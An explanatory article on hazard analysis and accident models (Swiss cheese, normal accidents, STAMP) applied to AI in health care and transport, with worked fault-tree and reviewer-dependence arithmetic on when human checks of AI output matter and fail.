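# Hazard analysis and accident modelling for AI in safety-critical services

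## Hazards, safeguards and models of how accidents happen

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before anyone is harmed. Accident models are general accounts of how accidents happen, which investigators use to explain particular ones. Both developed around factories, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. They now also have to cover artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly software that learns its behaviour from examples. Such software outlines organs for radiotherapy, reads mammograms, analyses emergency calls, renews prescriptions and drives cars.

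The engineer Nancy Leveson dates the field's modern form to the American missile programme. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) recounts that the United States Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people between 1952 and 1966 and blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Some engineers argued in the 1950s that safety had to be designed into an aircraft, as strength and stability were. The Air Force paid little attention until it began to build intercontinental missiles, which exploded often and carried no pilots, so it could not blame pilot error.

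### Loss, hazard, safeguard and human check

A driving lesson illustrates the basic terms. A loss is an outcome that the people affected want to prevent, in this case an injury in a collision. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough, such as the learner's car following a lorry too closely for its speed. Nothing happens while the lorry keeps moving, but the car will hit it if it stops suddenly. A safeguard is anything that stops an error from becoming a loss, whether a device, a rule or a person. The lesson has at least three: the brakes, the rule of staying two seconds behind the vehicle in front, and the instructor.

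The instructor is also a human check, meaning a safeguard in which a person can notice an error and has the time and authority to stop it. Each of these conditions can fail separately. An instructor who is reading a message does not notice the gap to the lorry closing, one who looks up when it is a metre away has no time to act, and one without a second brake pedal can shout but cannot stop the car. In each case the lesson has no human check, even though an instructor is in the passenger seat.

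This narrow sense of "hazard" is Leveson's. Her examples include a patient receiving a lethal dose of medicine, two aircraft closer than the minimum separation, and train doors opening between stations. Dobbe (2022) points out in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that this definition lets designers concentrate on states that the system should never enter and over which they have some control, such as a driving-school car being too close to a lorry whose movements the school cannot control.

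Suppose a learner driver brakes too late and hits a lorry, even though the brakes work exactly as intended. Leveson uses late braking to distinguish reliability from safety, which engineers often confuse. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses, and it is a property of the whole system, so nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

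The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, had the same structure. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief spurious signal, as engineers had expected. The software, as specified, interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and software had both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. Conversely, operators who were unreliable in the sense that they ignored the written procedure have prevented accidents that following it would have caused.

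### Chains of events

The oldest formal accident model, published by H. W. Heinrich in 1931, represents an accident as a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, reproduces its labels: social environment and ancestry, fault of the person, unsafe act or mechanical hazard, accident, injury. Removing one domino stops the rest from falling. Later versions dropped ancestry but kept the chain of events. For example, moisture corrodes a pressurised tank, the metal weakens, the tank bursts and fragments strike a worker. Engineers can break that chain at any link by coating the steel, making it thicker, lowering the pressure as the tank ages or putting a mesh screen around it. The method works well for physical breakdowns of this kind.

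It works less well when a person and a computer share the task. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, asked for clearance to use an approach called Rozo. A pilot then typed R into the navigation computer. The letter stood for Rozo on the paper chart, but in the computer it called up a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Nobody disputes these events. Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between the request and the keystroke:

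- the pilot's haste;
- the missing cross-check by the other pilot;
- the mismatch between chart and computer;
- a display that gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest;
- the airline's training;
- a supplier that had not told airlines about the mismatch;
- the lack of an international standard.

The Colombian investigators named four causes, all failings of the crew. A US jury later assigned 25 percent of the responsibility to the two companies that supplied the navigation system and its data.

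Analysts of an AI service need the chain of events, which requires a record of what data reached the software, what the software produced, who saw the output, and what they did and when. But as the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed, it is hard to trace causes back "through" a person, so the last person to touch the case tends to be treated as the cause. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would happen in a hospital if a chatbot recommended a medicine that the patient must not have, and the nurse now responsible for catching such errors took the blame. It uses Madeleine Elish's term for someone in that position, a "moral crumple zone". The chain also tends to leave out staff cuts and purchasing decisions, because they are conditions rather than events in the sequence.

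### The Swiss cheese model

The British psychologist James Reason studied small slips before he studied disasters. His interest began in the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into his teapot while a hungry cat howled at the door. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how that interest led to his accident model. In a pub in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin, and Reason added holes to them. Rob Lee later compared the model to Swiss cheese.

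Reason (2000), in *Human error*, gave doctors the version of this model that became famous. A dangerous technology has many layers of defence: devices such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as anaesthetists and pilots, and procedures. Every layer has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one layer usually does no harm, but a loss follows when holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, which are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Others come from latent conditions, which Reason compares to germs resident in the body. Designers, managers and writers of procedures create these conditions, often years earlier and sometimes through decisions that were sensible at the time. Latent conditions such as understaffing make errors more likely in the workplace. Latent conditions also create lasting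 weaknesses in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

In a clinic where software outlines the organs on a scan before radiotherapy, an analyst using the Swiss cheese model lists the safeguards between a wrong outline and the patient. These might be a doctor's review, a physicist's check of the plan and the therapists at the machine. The analyst then looks for weaknesses, or "holes", in each safeguard and asks which earlier decisions caused them. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, explain that this last step is the most useful because one flaw in a training programme can lead to a badly positioned patient on one occasion and wrongly outlined anatomy on another, so correcting it prevents both.

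Wong and Pawlicki doubt the easy remedy implied by the Swiss cheese model, which is to add another slice, or safeguard. When a second safeguard catches an error, hardly anyone notices that the first one let it through, so the first can deteriorate for years while the safety record stays good. Two safeguards may also share a weakness. In Wong and Pawlicki's example, a clinic has a second physicist repeat the check of each treatment plan. If the clinic is overloaded, both physicists hurry and may miss the same item.

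An invented example shows how much independence matters. If each physicist misses 5 percent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 errors. Now suppose the clinic is overloaded one day in ten, and each physicist misses 41 percent of errors on those days and 1 percent on other days. Each still misses 5 percent on average, but the probability that both miss the same error is 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01², which is about 0.017, or once in 59 errors. The overload is a common cause, a single condition that defeats two safeguards at once.

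Critics say that the Swiss cheese model hides common causes that can disable several defences at once. Kroll and colleagues describe it as a model "in which failure is assumed to be random". Leveson quotes an early passage in which Reason calls the chance of an accident finding holes in all the defences at one time "very small indeed", and contrasts it with the accident in Bhopal, India, where a Union Carbide chemical plant released a cloud of toxic gas in December 1984 that killed at least 2,000 people. The refrigeration unit, the gas scrubber, the flare tower, the water spray and several instruments were all out of action at the same time. An analyst who multiplied their separate failure rates would have dismissed that combination as too unlikely to consider. Yet the plant was losing money, and its managers had halved the maintenance and operating staff and switched off the refrigeration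 to cut costs.

Hopkins, a sociologist who has written extensively about industrial disasters, replies that the critics have misread Reason. Reason's fuller 1997 diagram traces the holes back to workplace and organisational conditions, and it allows one condition to open several holes. Hopkins argues that major accidents occur because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and that asking why leads to "possibly a small number" of organisational causes. Reason's 2000 article supports this reading, since it describes mishaps as "far from being random" and prone to recurrent patterns.

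Hopkins is right about the text, but many people work from the picture. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that the 2000 version left out the causal pathways of the earlier diagram, and he explains the model as one in which the holes "open and close at random". He also surveyed 85 volunteers, mostly from health care quality and policy, who said they knew the model well. Their answers fitted the model on an average of 15.3 of 23 items, where guessing would have scored 11.5, and only three in ten recognised an active failure as one of the holes. An analyst who uses the model on an AI service therefore also has to ask which single condition would open holes in two layers on the same day, since the drawing does not prompt that question.

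### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow took a more pessimistic view, which *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies to AI. Perrow argued that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have an accident that its operators cannot understand while it is happening. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot follow, and coupling is tight when a problem in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in how the system can behave, however rare they are. Reorganising does not help much, in Perrow's view, because local freedom to decide loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and central control does the reverse.

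An analyst who applies the theory to a hospital or an ambulance service examines how its parts are connected and how much slack there is between them. Coupling tightens when software passes its result straight to the next step, without a pause for a person to question it. Each added data feed or model increases complexity, and safety features can too. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges contradicted each other and made the operators more confused. Williams and Yampolskiy expect software that explains an AI system's malfunctions to have the same effect if the explanation is wrong and the operator believes it.

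Researchers based mainly at Berkeley and Michigan looked for counterexamples and found them. Reason summarises their studies of American aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, which did complex work under time pressure for years with almost no catastrophic failures. In an emergency, the experts on the spot make the decisions, and the ordinary hierarchy returns afterwards. Williams and Yampolskiy follow Shrivastava and colleagues in reconciling the two schools by considering how organisations change over time. The staff of a reliable organisation gradually adapt the written procedures to save effort, and the system becomes less tightly coordinated. It copes until a sudden demand requires close coordination that people no longer practise.

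Perrow's theory is more useful for judging a kind of system than for improving one. A hospital could learn from it that its network of AI tools is dangerous without learning which states of the network would hurt a patient. Knowing that an accident is inevitable also doesn't help a designer much if the accident may come long after the system has gone out of use, a point that Shrivastava and colleagues make against the Swiss cheese model.

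### STAMP

Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures to control a system's behaviour. A controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. It issues control actions to a process and receives feedback about the state of that process. To choose an action, it needs a process model, which represents the current state of the process and how that state can change. A thermostat has one of the simplest process models, consisting of the current temperature, the set temperature and one or two rules. A sensor updates the current temperature in the model, and the thermostat switches the heater on or off.

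Control requires four things: a goal, a means of acting, a means of observing and a process model. When the process model does not match reality, the controller can go wrong in four ways:

- it gives an unsafe command;
- it withholds a command that safety requires;
- it gives a suitable command too early or too late;
- it stops a command too soon or applies it for too long.

STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP, searches for these four errors systematically.

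The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in the 1980s, and 193 people died. The captain had sailed believing that the bow doors were shut. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light to show their position. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin, and the first officer, who was supposed to watch them close, had left early to keep to the schedule. An analysis based on a chain of events traces the accident to the sleeping crewman, while a STAMP analysis traces it to the missing feedback about the doors and then to the level above, where a similar control loop connects managers with crews. The company had pressed its officers to sail on time. Regulators and legislators form further levels, each acting on the one below and depending on reports from it.

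Wong and Pawlicki describe a less serious case that is closer to AI. Therapists were treating a breast cancer patient with a system that compares the surface of the body with a stored reference. By default, the system had loaded the reference for a different part of the treatment. After the first beam, a therapist noticed that the patient's position had changed. The displacement was below the threshold for action, so the team checked the board that supported the patient, found it correct and gave the second beam. Only then did they notice that the system, though measuring accurately, was using the wrong reference. The STAMP analysis also examined the planner, the manager and the manufacturers, and found that similar incidents at the organisation's other centres had not become widely known.

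Dobbe adds that when a service uses AI, the human controller needs a model of the software's behaviour as well as of the patient or the road. He also applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system acted on illegitimate inputs, did not model how an accusation affected a family, and had goals that included no safeguard.

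STAMP's breadth has drawbacks for its users. Wong and Pawlicki report that health care staff find its concepts unfamiliar and its control diagrams hard to draw. In the comparisons they cite, analyses based on STAMP found more causal factors than conventional root cause analysis, though a longer list is not necessarily more useful. Leveson distrusts probabilities of failure, so a department with fifty findings and money to address only five gets little help from STAMP in ranking them. Hopkins thinks the approach is sound and very similar to Reason's.

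### What AI changes

All four models were developed for systems whose designers could specify what most of the parts should do. Leveson defines failure relative to such a specification, so without a stated requirement, no behaviour can count as a failure. A learned model has training examples and a score to maximise instead of a specification. Kroll and colleagues cite a program that selected high-risk patients in the United States for extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still underestimated those needs. An analyst looking for a broken link or a hole in a slice would have found none, because the error was in what the developers had asked the program to predict.

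Engineers usually treat component failures as random, but a learned model's errors cluster in cases unlike those it learned from. Williams and Yampolskiy point to image classifiers that did well on test data but misread a picture after a single pixel was changed. They also cite software that developers had trained on noisy data to make it robust, but that still failed catastrophically in ways no training run had shown. They find a precedent in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted themselves to the plant they ran. During long quiet periods, the plant's signals were too uniform to keep the controller's estimates accurate. The estimates drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate, which produced enough information to correct them.

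An average error rate is a poor guide to how a program performs on unusual cases. A program that errs on 1 percent of scans may err on half of those that show a rare anatomy. If the doctor who reviews its work also sees few such patients, the two will tend to miss the same cases, and the review will catch fewer of the program's errors than the doctor's overall accuracy suggests.

Updates are a further problem because a supplier can change how software behaves overnight, whereas a pump that has passed inspection stays the same until someone replaces it. In the radiotherapy case, the staff did not know about an update that affected how they switched off old reference surfaces. In STAMP's terms, the controllers' model of the process was out of date. Changes to a system can also make earlier safety evidence less reliable. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing defended a new subsystem of the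 737 MAX by citing its good record in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that the company had not explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Test results for one version of an AI model are similarly weak evidence about the next.

### The case for treating AI as a system safety problem

Dobbe takes seven lessons from Leveson's book and draws a consequence for AI from each:

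1. Reliable components do not make a system safe. Developers should look for hazards in the whole service, including what people do with the output.
2. Chains of events leave out much of what causes an accident. Organisations should state the constraints that the service must obey and make someone responsible for each.
3. Probability is not the best language for safety. Training makes bad outputs rarer without ruling them out, so the service needs explicit safety conditions and fail-safes outside the model.
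4. Operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings. Designers, operators and the people affected need matching pictures of how the system behaves.
5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe. Serious software accidents mostly come from flawed requirements, so hazard analysis has to cover the software and the suppliers behind it.
6. Systems drift towards higher risk. Audits, investigations and incident reports can detect the drift.
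7. Blame is the enemy of safety. People report problems only where it is safe for them to do so.

A crash in Florida in May 2016 shows how the second lesson applies. A Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The company's statement stressed the driver's duty to stay attentive. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system could not identify a crossing lorry and that its design let drivers disengage for long periods. Dobbe derives two constraints from these findings. The car must either detect such predictable scenes or operate only where missing one cannot create a hazard, and it must prevent long disengagement. He concedes that in 2022 nobody had a workable way to build such constraints into learned models at scale, which is why much of his advice concerns what surrounds the model. He adds that the analysis will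 sometimes show that a service should not use AI at all.

Kroll and colleagues argue more combatively that AI developers mistake tests of a component for evidence of safety. They consider benchmarks, filters, training a model towards desired behaviour and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour all necessary, but argue that none of them shows how safe a hospital or a road will be with the model in use. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters: organisations underestimate risk; incentives reward release and growth; constant haste reduces safety margins; bad news does not reach senior managers; safe components do not guarantee a safe system; and designers shift responsibility to operators and users.

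The fifth of these has the firmest support, since the Mars lander alone is enough to prove it. The organisational lessons have weaker support. Kroll and colleagues draw them from disasters, but also write that the same preconditions "exist widely within the information technology sector". If so, an inspector cannot tell from haste and silence alone which service will hurt someone. That would require a comparison with organisations that had the same habits but no disaster.

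Accounts of the same accident can differ even on the facts, depending on the accident model used. Kroll and colleagues write that investigators of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure by the operators, whereas Reason writes that the operators violated procedures and switched off one safety system after another.

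## The argument that automation removes the human checks that matter most

In the early 1980s, engineers who automated power stations, chemical plants and cockpits often regarded the human operator as the unreliable part. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that as automation becomes more advanced, more may depend on the operator, who becomes less able to help. Her paper is the usual starting point for the broader argument that automation removes human checks where they matter most.

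### Bainbridge's argument

Automation leaves an operator two jobs: monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge's reasons for expecting people to do both badly amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, including abnormal situations.
2. An abnormal situation takes more skill than a normal one, because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work.
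3. Operators keep that skill, and their sense of what the process is doing, only by running the process themselves.
4. People cannot keep watching for an event that hardly ever happens.

The conclusion is that an automated plant needs its operator most in the situations for which automation has prepared the operator least.

To support the third premise, Bainbridge cites studies of operators changing a plant's output. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly, while beginners overshot and corrected repeatedly. An expert who has spent years only watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Operators who ran a plant by hand also used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its behaviour, but operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time. The fourth premise comes from vigilance experiments, in which even highly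 motivated people could not watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour.

More practice would not enable operators to check a computer's decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are right. The operator cannot follow the calculation at the computer's speed and, when their decisions differ, has no clear reason to prefer human judgement.

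These points apply better to some AI services than to others. The half-hour limit fits a driver supervising a car on an empty motorway more closely than a doctor who has to respond to one AI report after another. People can also sometimes monitor software without following its calculation. A doctor may catch an error by knowing something the software never received, such as what the patient said that morning.

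Bainbridge also thought that designers could avoid much of the problem if they spent the money. They could let operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, train them on simulators, and have the plant shut down automatically where that is simple and cheap. She suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

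To apply to AI, the argument must also assume that the software makes a large share of its errors in unusual cases, as learned models tend to do. If the people reviewing those cases are also out of practice, human review is weakest in the cases where the software is least reliable.

Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the United States Digital Service, wrote in Military Times in March 2026 that employing someone only to sign off what a machine does is "a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine introduced in 1982, whose software flaws contributed to six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. The machine often halted with a poorly explained error message, and operators got used to pressing P to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. The case is good evidence against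 asking people to confirm a machine's actions without giving them any grounds for refusing, but weaker evidence against using reviewers who can see the patient's scan as well as the machine's message.

### Four ways to lose a check

An organisation can remove the person by abolishing the post or by letting the software act before anyone looks, but neither is usual yet. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. In most services, then, a person is still present, but it is harder to establish whether that person works as a check.

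A person may remain in place to check a machine but rely on its output. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice and to miss what it does not flag. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes a possible case involving an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The testing company used voice recognition software to find people who had sat the test for others, and two staff members had to agree before a flagged result became invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. That figure alone should have raised doubts, yet the reviewers classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid and the rest as questionable, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann thinks automation bias is likely but notes that the reviewers may never have had the skill to compare voices.

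Automation bias also includes missing what the machine fails to report. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four AI models 64 written radiology scenarios, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped around a lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in only 8 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the model. A doctor who uses such a report to decide where to look could miss the same finding. Shin did not test doctors, but cites an experiment in which physicians performed about 40 percent worse when given inaccurate advice on chest X-rays than when given accurate advice. The effect was similar whether the experimenters attributed the advice to an AI or to a human colleague,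 which suggests that people defer to advice in general, not only to machines.

The person may also lose the skill to notice errors. This loss is slow and doesn't show in a service's results while the software is performing well. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Researchers have since looked for a similar decline among doctors who use AI in colonoscopy.

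Lastly, a skilled and sceptical person may lack the time or authority to intervene. Hoffmann cites a US government investigation that found many crashes in which driver-assistance software had handed control to the driver less than one second before impact. Her example of missing authority is NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Its supplier tells doctors that the score should only inform their decisions, but many states require doctors to consult the program, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore follow the score even when a patient in pain needs opioids.

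*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight in which a reviewer is present but cannot judge independently. It recommends a minimum amount of review time for safety-critical decisions, access to the primary evidence, and a defined way to override the software. A legal duty to appoint an overseer does not by itself guarantee any of these. The right remedy also depends on what the reviewer lacks. Practice restores skill, but it does not help a reviewer who has only ten seconds per case. Extra time is of little use if the reviewer can see only the AI's summary.

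### Drawing the check as a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from a loss to the combinations of events that could cause it. Under the procedure in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the analyst writes down the unwanted outcome, called the top event, then finds its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of each of those. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either a blocked tap or no supply to it. An analyst who jumped straight to a burst main would overlook the blockage. Each branch ends at a basic event, such as a failed valve, that the analyst has no reason to break down further.

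Gates connect the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. For a service in which a person reviews an AI's results, the four ways to lose a check fit under an OR gate:

- **AND:** a wrong result reaches the patient
  - the AI produces a wrong result
  - **OR:** the reviewer does not stop it
    - nobody reviews the case
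    - the reviewer relies on the AI's answer
    - the reviewer lacks the skill to see the error
    - the reviewer lacks the time or authority to stop it

If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it. The probability at an OR gate is one minus the product of the probabilities that each event does not occur. If each of the four ways has a 5 percent chance of defeating the review, the reviewer fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Removing the reviewer raises that probability to 100 percent, and every error the AI makes reaches the patient.

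### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an AI service handles 9,900 routine cases and 100 unusual ones. The AI errs in 0.1 percent of the routine cases and 20 percent of the unusual ones, and a reviewer misses 20 percent of its errors in each group.

| | Routine | Unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| AI errors | 9.9 | 20 | 29.9 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 7.9 | 16 | 23.9 |
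| Errors that get through | 2.0 | 4 | 6.0 |

About 6 errors get through with the reviewer and about 30 without. Two thirds of the errors the reviewer catches are in the unusual 1 percent of cases. The reviewer catches one error in every 1,250 routine cases, so the work would feel nearly pointless most of the time.

The statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a measure in 1969 that gives "matters most" an exact meaning. The Birnbaum importance of a safeguard is the rise in the probability of the loss when the safeguard goes from perfect to failed:

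importance = P(loss if the safeguard fails) − P(loss if the safeguard works)

If every error that gets through counts as a loss, the probability of loss is zero with a perfect reviewer and equals the AI's error rate with a failed one. The reviewer's importance is therefore 0.001 in a routine case and 0.2 in an unusual one, which is 200 times as high.

The reviewer's own miss rate does not appear in this result, so a careful reviewer and a careless one have the same importance. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, describe this as a possible weakness of the measure. An analyst can use Birnbaum's measure to find the cases where a check is worth having, but needs other evidence to know whether the check works. Multiplying the importance by the miss rate gives what the service would gain from a perfect reviewer, which is 0.04 per unusual case and 0.0002 per routine case.

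If the reviewer read only the 100 unusual cases, about 14 errors would get through, and the reviewer would do 1 percent of the work. But those cases are hard to identify in advance, since software that misreads an unusual case may also classify it as routine. Services also differ a good deal in how much review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other 29.6 percent.

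### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

As with the two overloaded physicists, multiplying the AI's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate underestimates how often errors get through if the same cause can make both fail. A blurred image may mislead both the software and the doctor, and a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its mistake. NASA's handbook gives an example of three components that each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion uses. If 1 percent of each component's failures came from a cause that affects all three, they would fail together about once in 100,000 uses.

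Analysts of nuclear power plants have long used a set of formulas for human errors that depend on each other. The formulas come from a 1983 handbook, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate them as one equation. If a person fails at a task with probability *k* when nothing has gone wrong before, the probability after an earlier failure is

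*d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*

where *d* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The handbook applies this to successive actions by plant staff, but the same equation can describe a reviewer who follows an AI. With *k* at 20 percent, it gives these results for the 10,000 cases:

| Dependence | *d* | AI errors the reviewer misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 6 |
| Low | 1/20 | 24% | 7 |
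| Moderate | 1/7 | 31% | 9 |
| High | 1/2 | 60% | 18 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30 |

At high dependence, the reviewer still reads every case but lets through about 18 errors, three times as many as an independent reviewer would. Anyone auditing the service by counting completed reviews would notice no difference.

The percentages behind these levels had no documented basis, and the handbook recommended revising them. Yang and Park tried to estimate them from students operating a simulated reactor. The estimated degree of dependence ranged from 20 to 100 percent across eight pairs of actions, but each estimate came from only one or two occasions when both actions failed.

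Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about people and AI in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, from tasks that included checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. Panels of three raters without AI help were wrong on 37.5 percent of all the items, and on 63.3 percent of the items that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models got wrong. Many of the same items were evidently hard for both the raters and the model, even though these raters had not seen the model's answers.

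When raters could choose among candidate answers from Sonnet, their error rate on the items it got wrong rose to 79.4 percent. They improved on the items it got right, so their overall accuracy fell only from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. A hospital that tracked only its staff's average accuracy would miss a loss like this. The raters were not specialists, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models often fail. They also caution that their comparison does not establish that Sonnet's help caused the change.

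People can share mistakes with other people too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programming teams worked separately and still made correlated errors. It concludes that a particular person's independence from a particular machine has to be measured, and that the way an organisation arranges a review can easily destroy that independence. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models. On those tasks, a second AI would have been a less independent reviewer than a panel of people.

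### The break-even rule

Comparing an AI with the worker it replaces is misleading if someone used to check the worker. Let *e* be the worker's error rate, *m* the share of those errors that the reviewer missed, and *a* the AI's error rate. The old process let through *e* × *m* errors per case, and an AI working alone lets through *a*. Replacing both people therefore reduces errors only if

*a* < *e* × *m*

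If the worker erred in 1 percent of cases and the reviewer missed 20 percent of those errors, the old process let errors through in 0.2 percent of cases. An AI working without a reviewer has to err less often than that to be an improvement. The AI in the worked example errs in 0.3 percent of cases, which is less than a third of the worker's rate, but over 10,000 cases it would let through 30 errors where the old process let through 20.

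If the service keeps a reviewer who misses a share *n* of the AI's errors, the condition becomes *a* × *n* < *e* × *m*. If the reviewer misses 60 percent, the AI service lets through 18 errors, still slightly fewer than the old process. Automation can therefore weaken a check and still reduce harm, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

The comparison depends heavily on an accurate estimate of *m*. A reviewer who trained in the same clinic as the worker may miss the same errors. If the old reviewer missed 40 percent of the worker's errors, the old process let through 40 errors, and the AI working alone is an improvement. People who defend a human check because of its reputation can hold the software to too high a standard.

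Averages can also mislead in the other direction. If the AI became perfect on routine cases but did not improve on unusual ones, its overall error rate would fall by a third. Working alone, it would still let through 20 errors, all in the unusual cases, where a reviewer is most useful. The rule also counts every error as equally harmful, so a service should give errors in unusual cases more weight if they are more likely to kill.

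### The case for fewer human checks

The fault tree above has no branch for a reviewer who changes a correct answer to a wrong one, although people do this. NASA's handbook warns that crews responding to a fault sometimes make it worse. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters without AI help were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of items and wrong where Sonnet was right on 15.5 percent, so a service that always let the raters overrule the model would have been less accurate than the model alone.

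In the worked example, the reviewer catches about 24 errors but also reads 9,970 correct results. If the reviewer wrongly changes one correct result in 417, the review does as much harm as good. This threshold is about one in 1,250 for routine cases and one in five for unusual cases. The objection is therefore a good reason to drop the review only for routine cases, if the service can identify them.

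Review also takes time, and some patients get worse while they wait. If waiting harmed one patient in 500, the delay would cause 20 losses in 10,000 cases and cancel most of the benefit of the 24 catches. Bainbridge accepted that a plant that can fail too fast for people to respond, within seconds, needs a reliable automatic response. She wrote that nobody should build such a plant if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their work.

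### AI as an added safeguard

So far a person has checked the AI's work, but the AI can also check the person's. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects to a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because none identified more than 70 percent of hazards. Suppose a researcher notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI notices 70 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, of hazards. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and notices only half, the AI cuts the missed hazards from 50 to 15 percent. In a fault tree, the AI missing the hazard is an additional event under the AND gate, so an accident requires one more failure.

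Radpour's figures are illustrative, not trial results, but the argument holds even if the AI tends to miss the same hazards as the researcher. If the AI missed 65 percent of the hazards that the researcher missed, the figure for high dependence, 13 percent of hazards would escape both, compared with 20 percent for the researcher alone. Some benefit could also remain if the researcher became less careful. With independent misses, the researcher's miss rate would have to rise from 20 to 67 percent before the pair did worse than the researcher had done alone, but with high dependence it would have to rise only to 31 percent. Radpour acknowledges that people may defer to the AI, and regards shared errors as the most dangerous kind.

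He is less convincing when he treats false alarms as a nuisance compared with missed hazards. The Therac-25's operators learned to ignore its messages because so many were meaningless, and Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses people. If an AI interrupts too often, its users can come to dismiss its warnings even when the hazard is real.

Bainbridge discussed machines that counteract human error, from simple interlocks to programs that check the effects of an operator's actions. With such a check, the person still does the work, which keeps them in practice, and they can reach a decision before seeing the machine's result. Automation bias is still possible, because people may search less carefully if they expect the machine to find what they miss.

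An AI can also check another AI. In Shin's study, a second, open-ended AI check was tested on 24 scenarios and restored every dangerous finding that the narrowly instructed models had left out. It succeeded because the models were able to report those findings and only the instruction had stopped them. The check would still have missed any finding that neither model could recognise.

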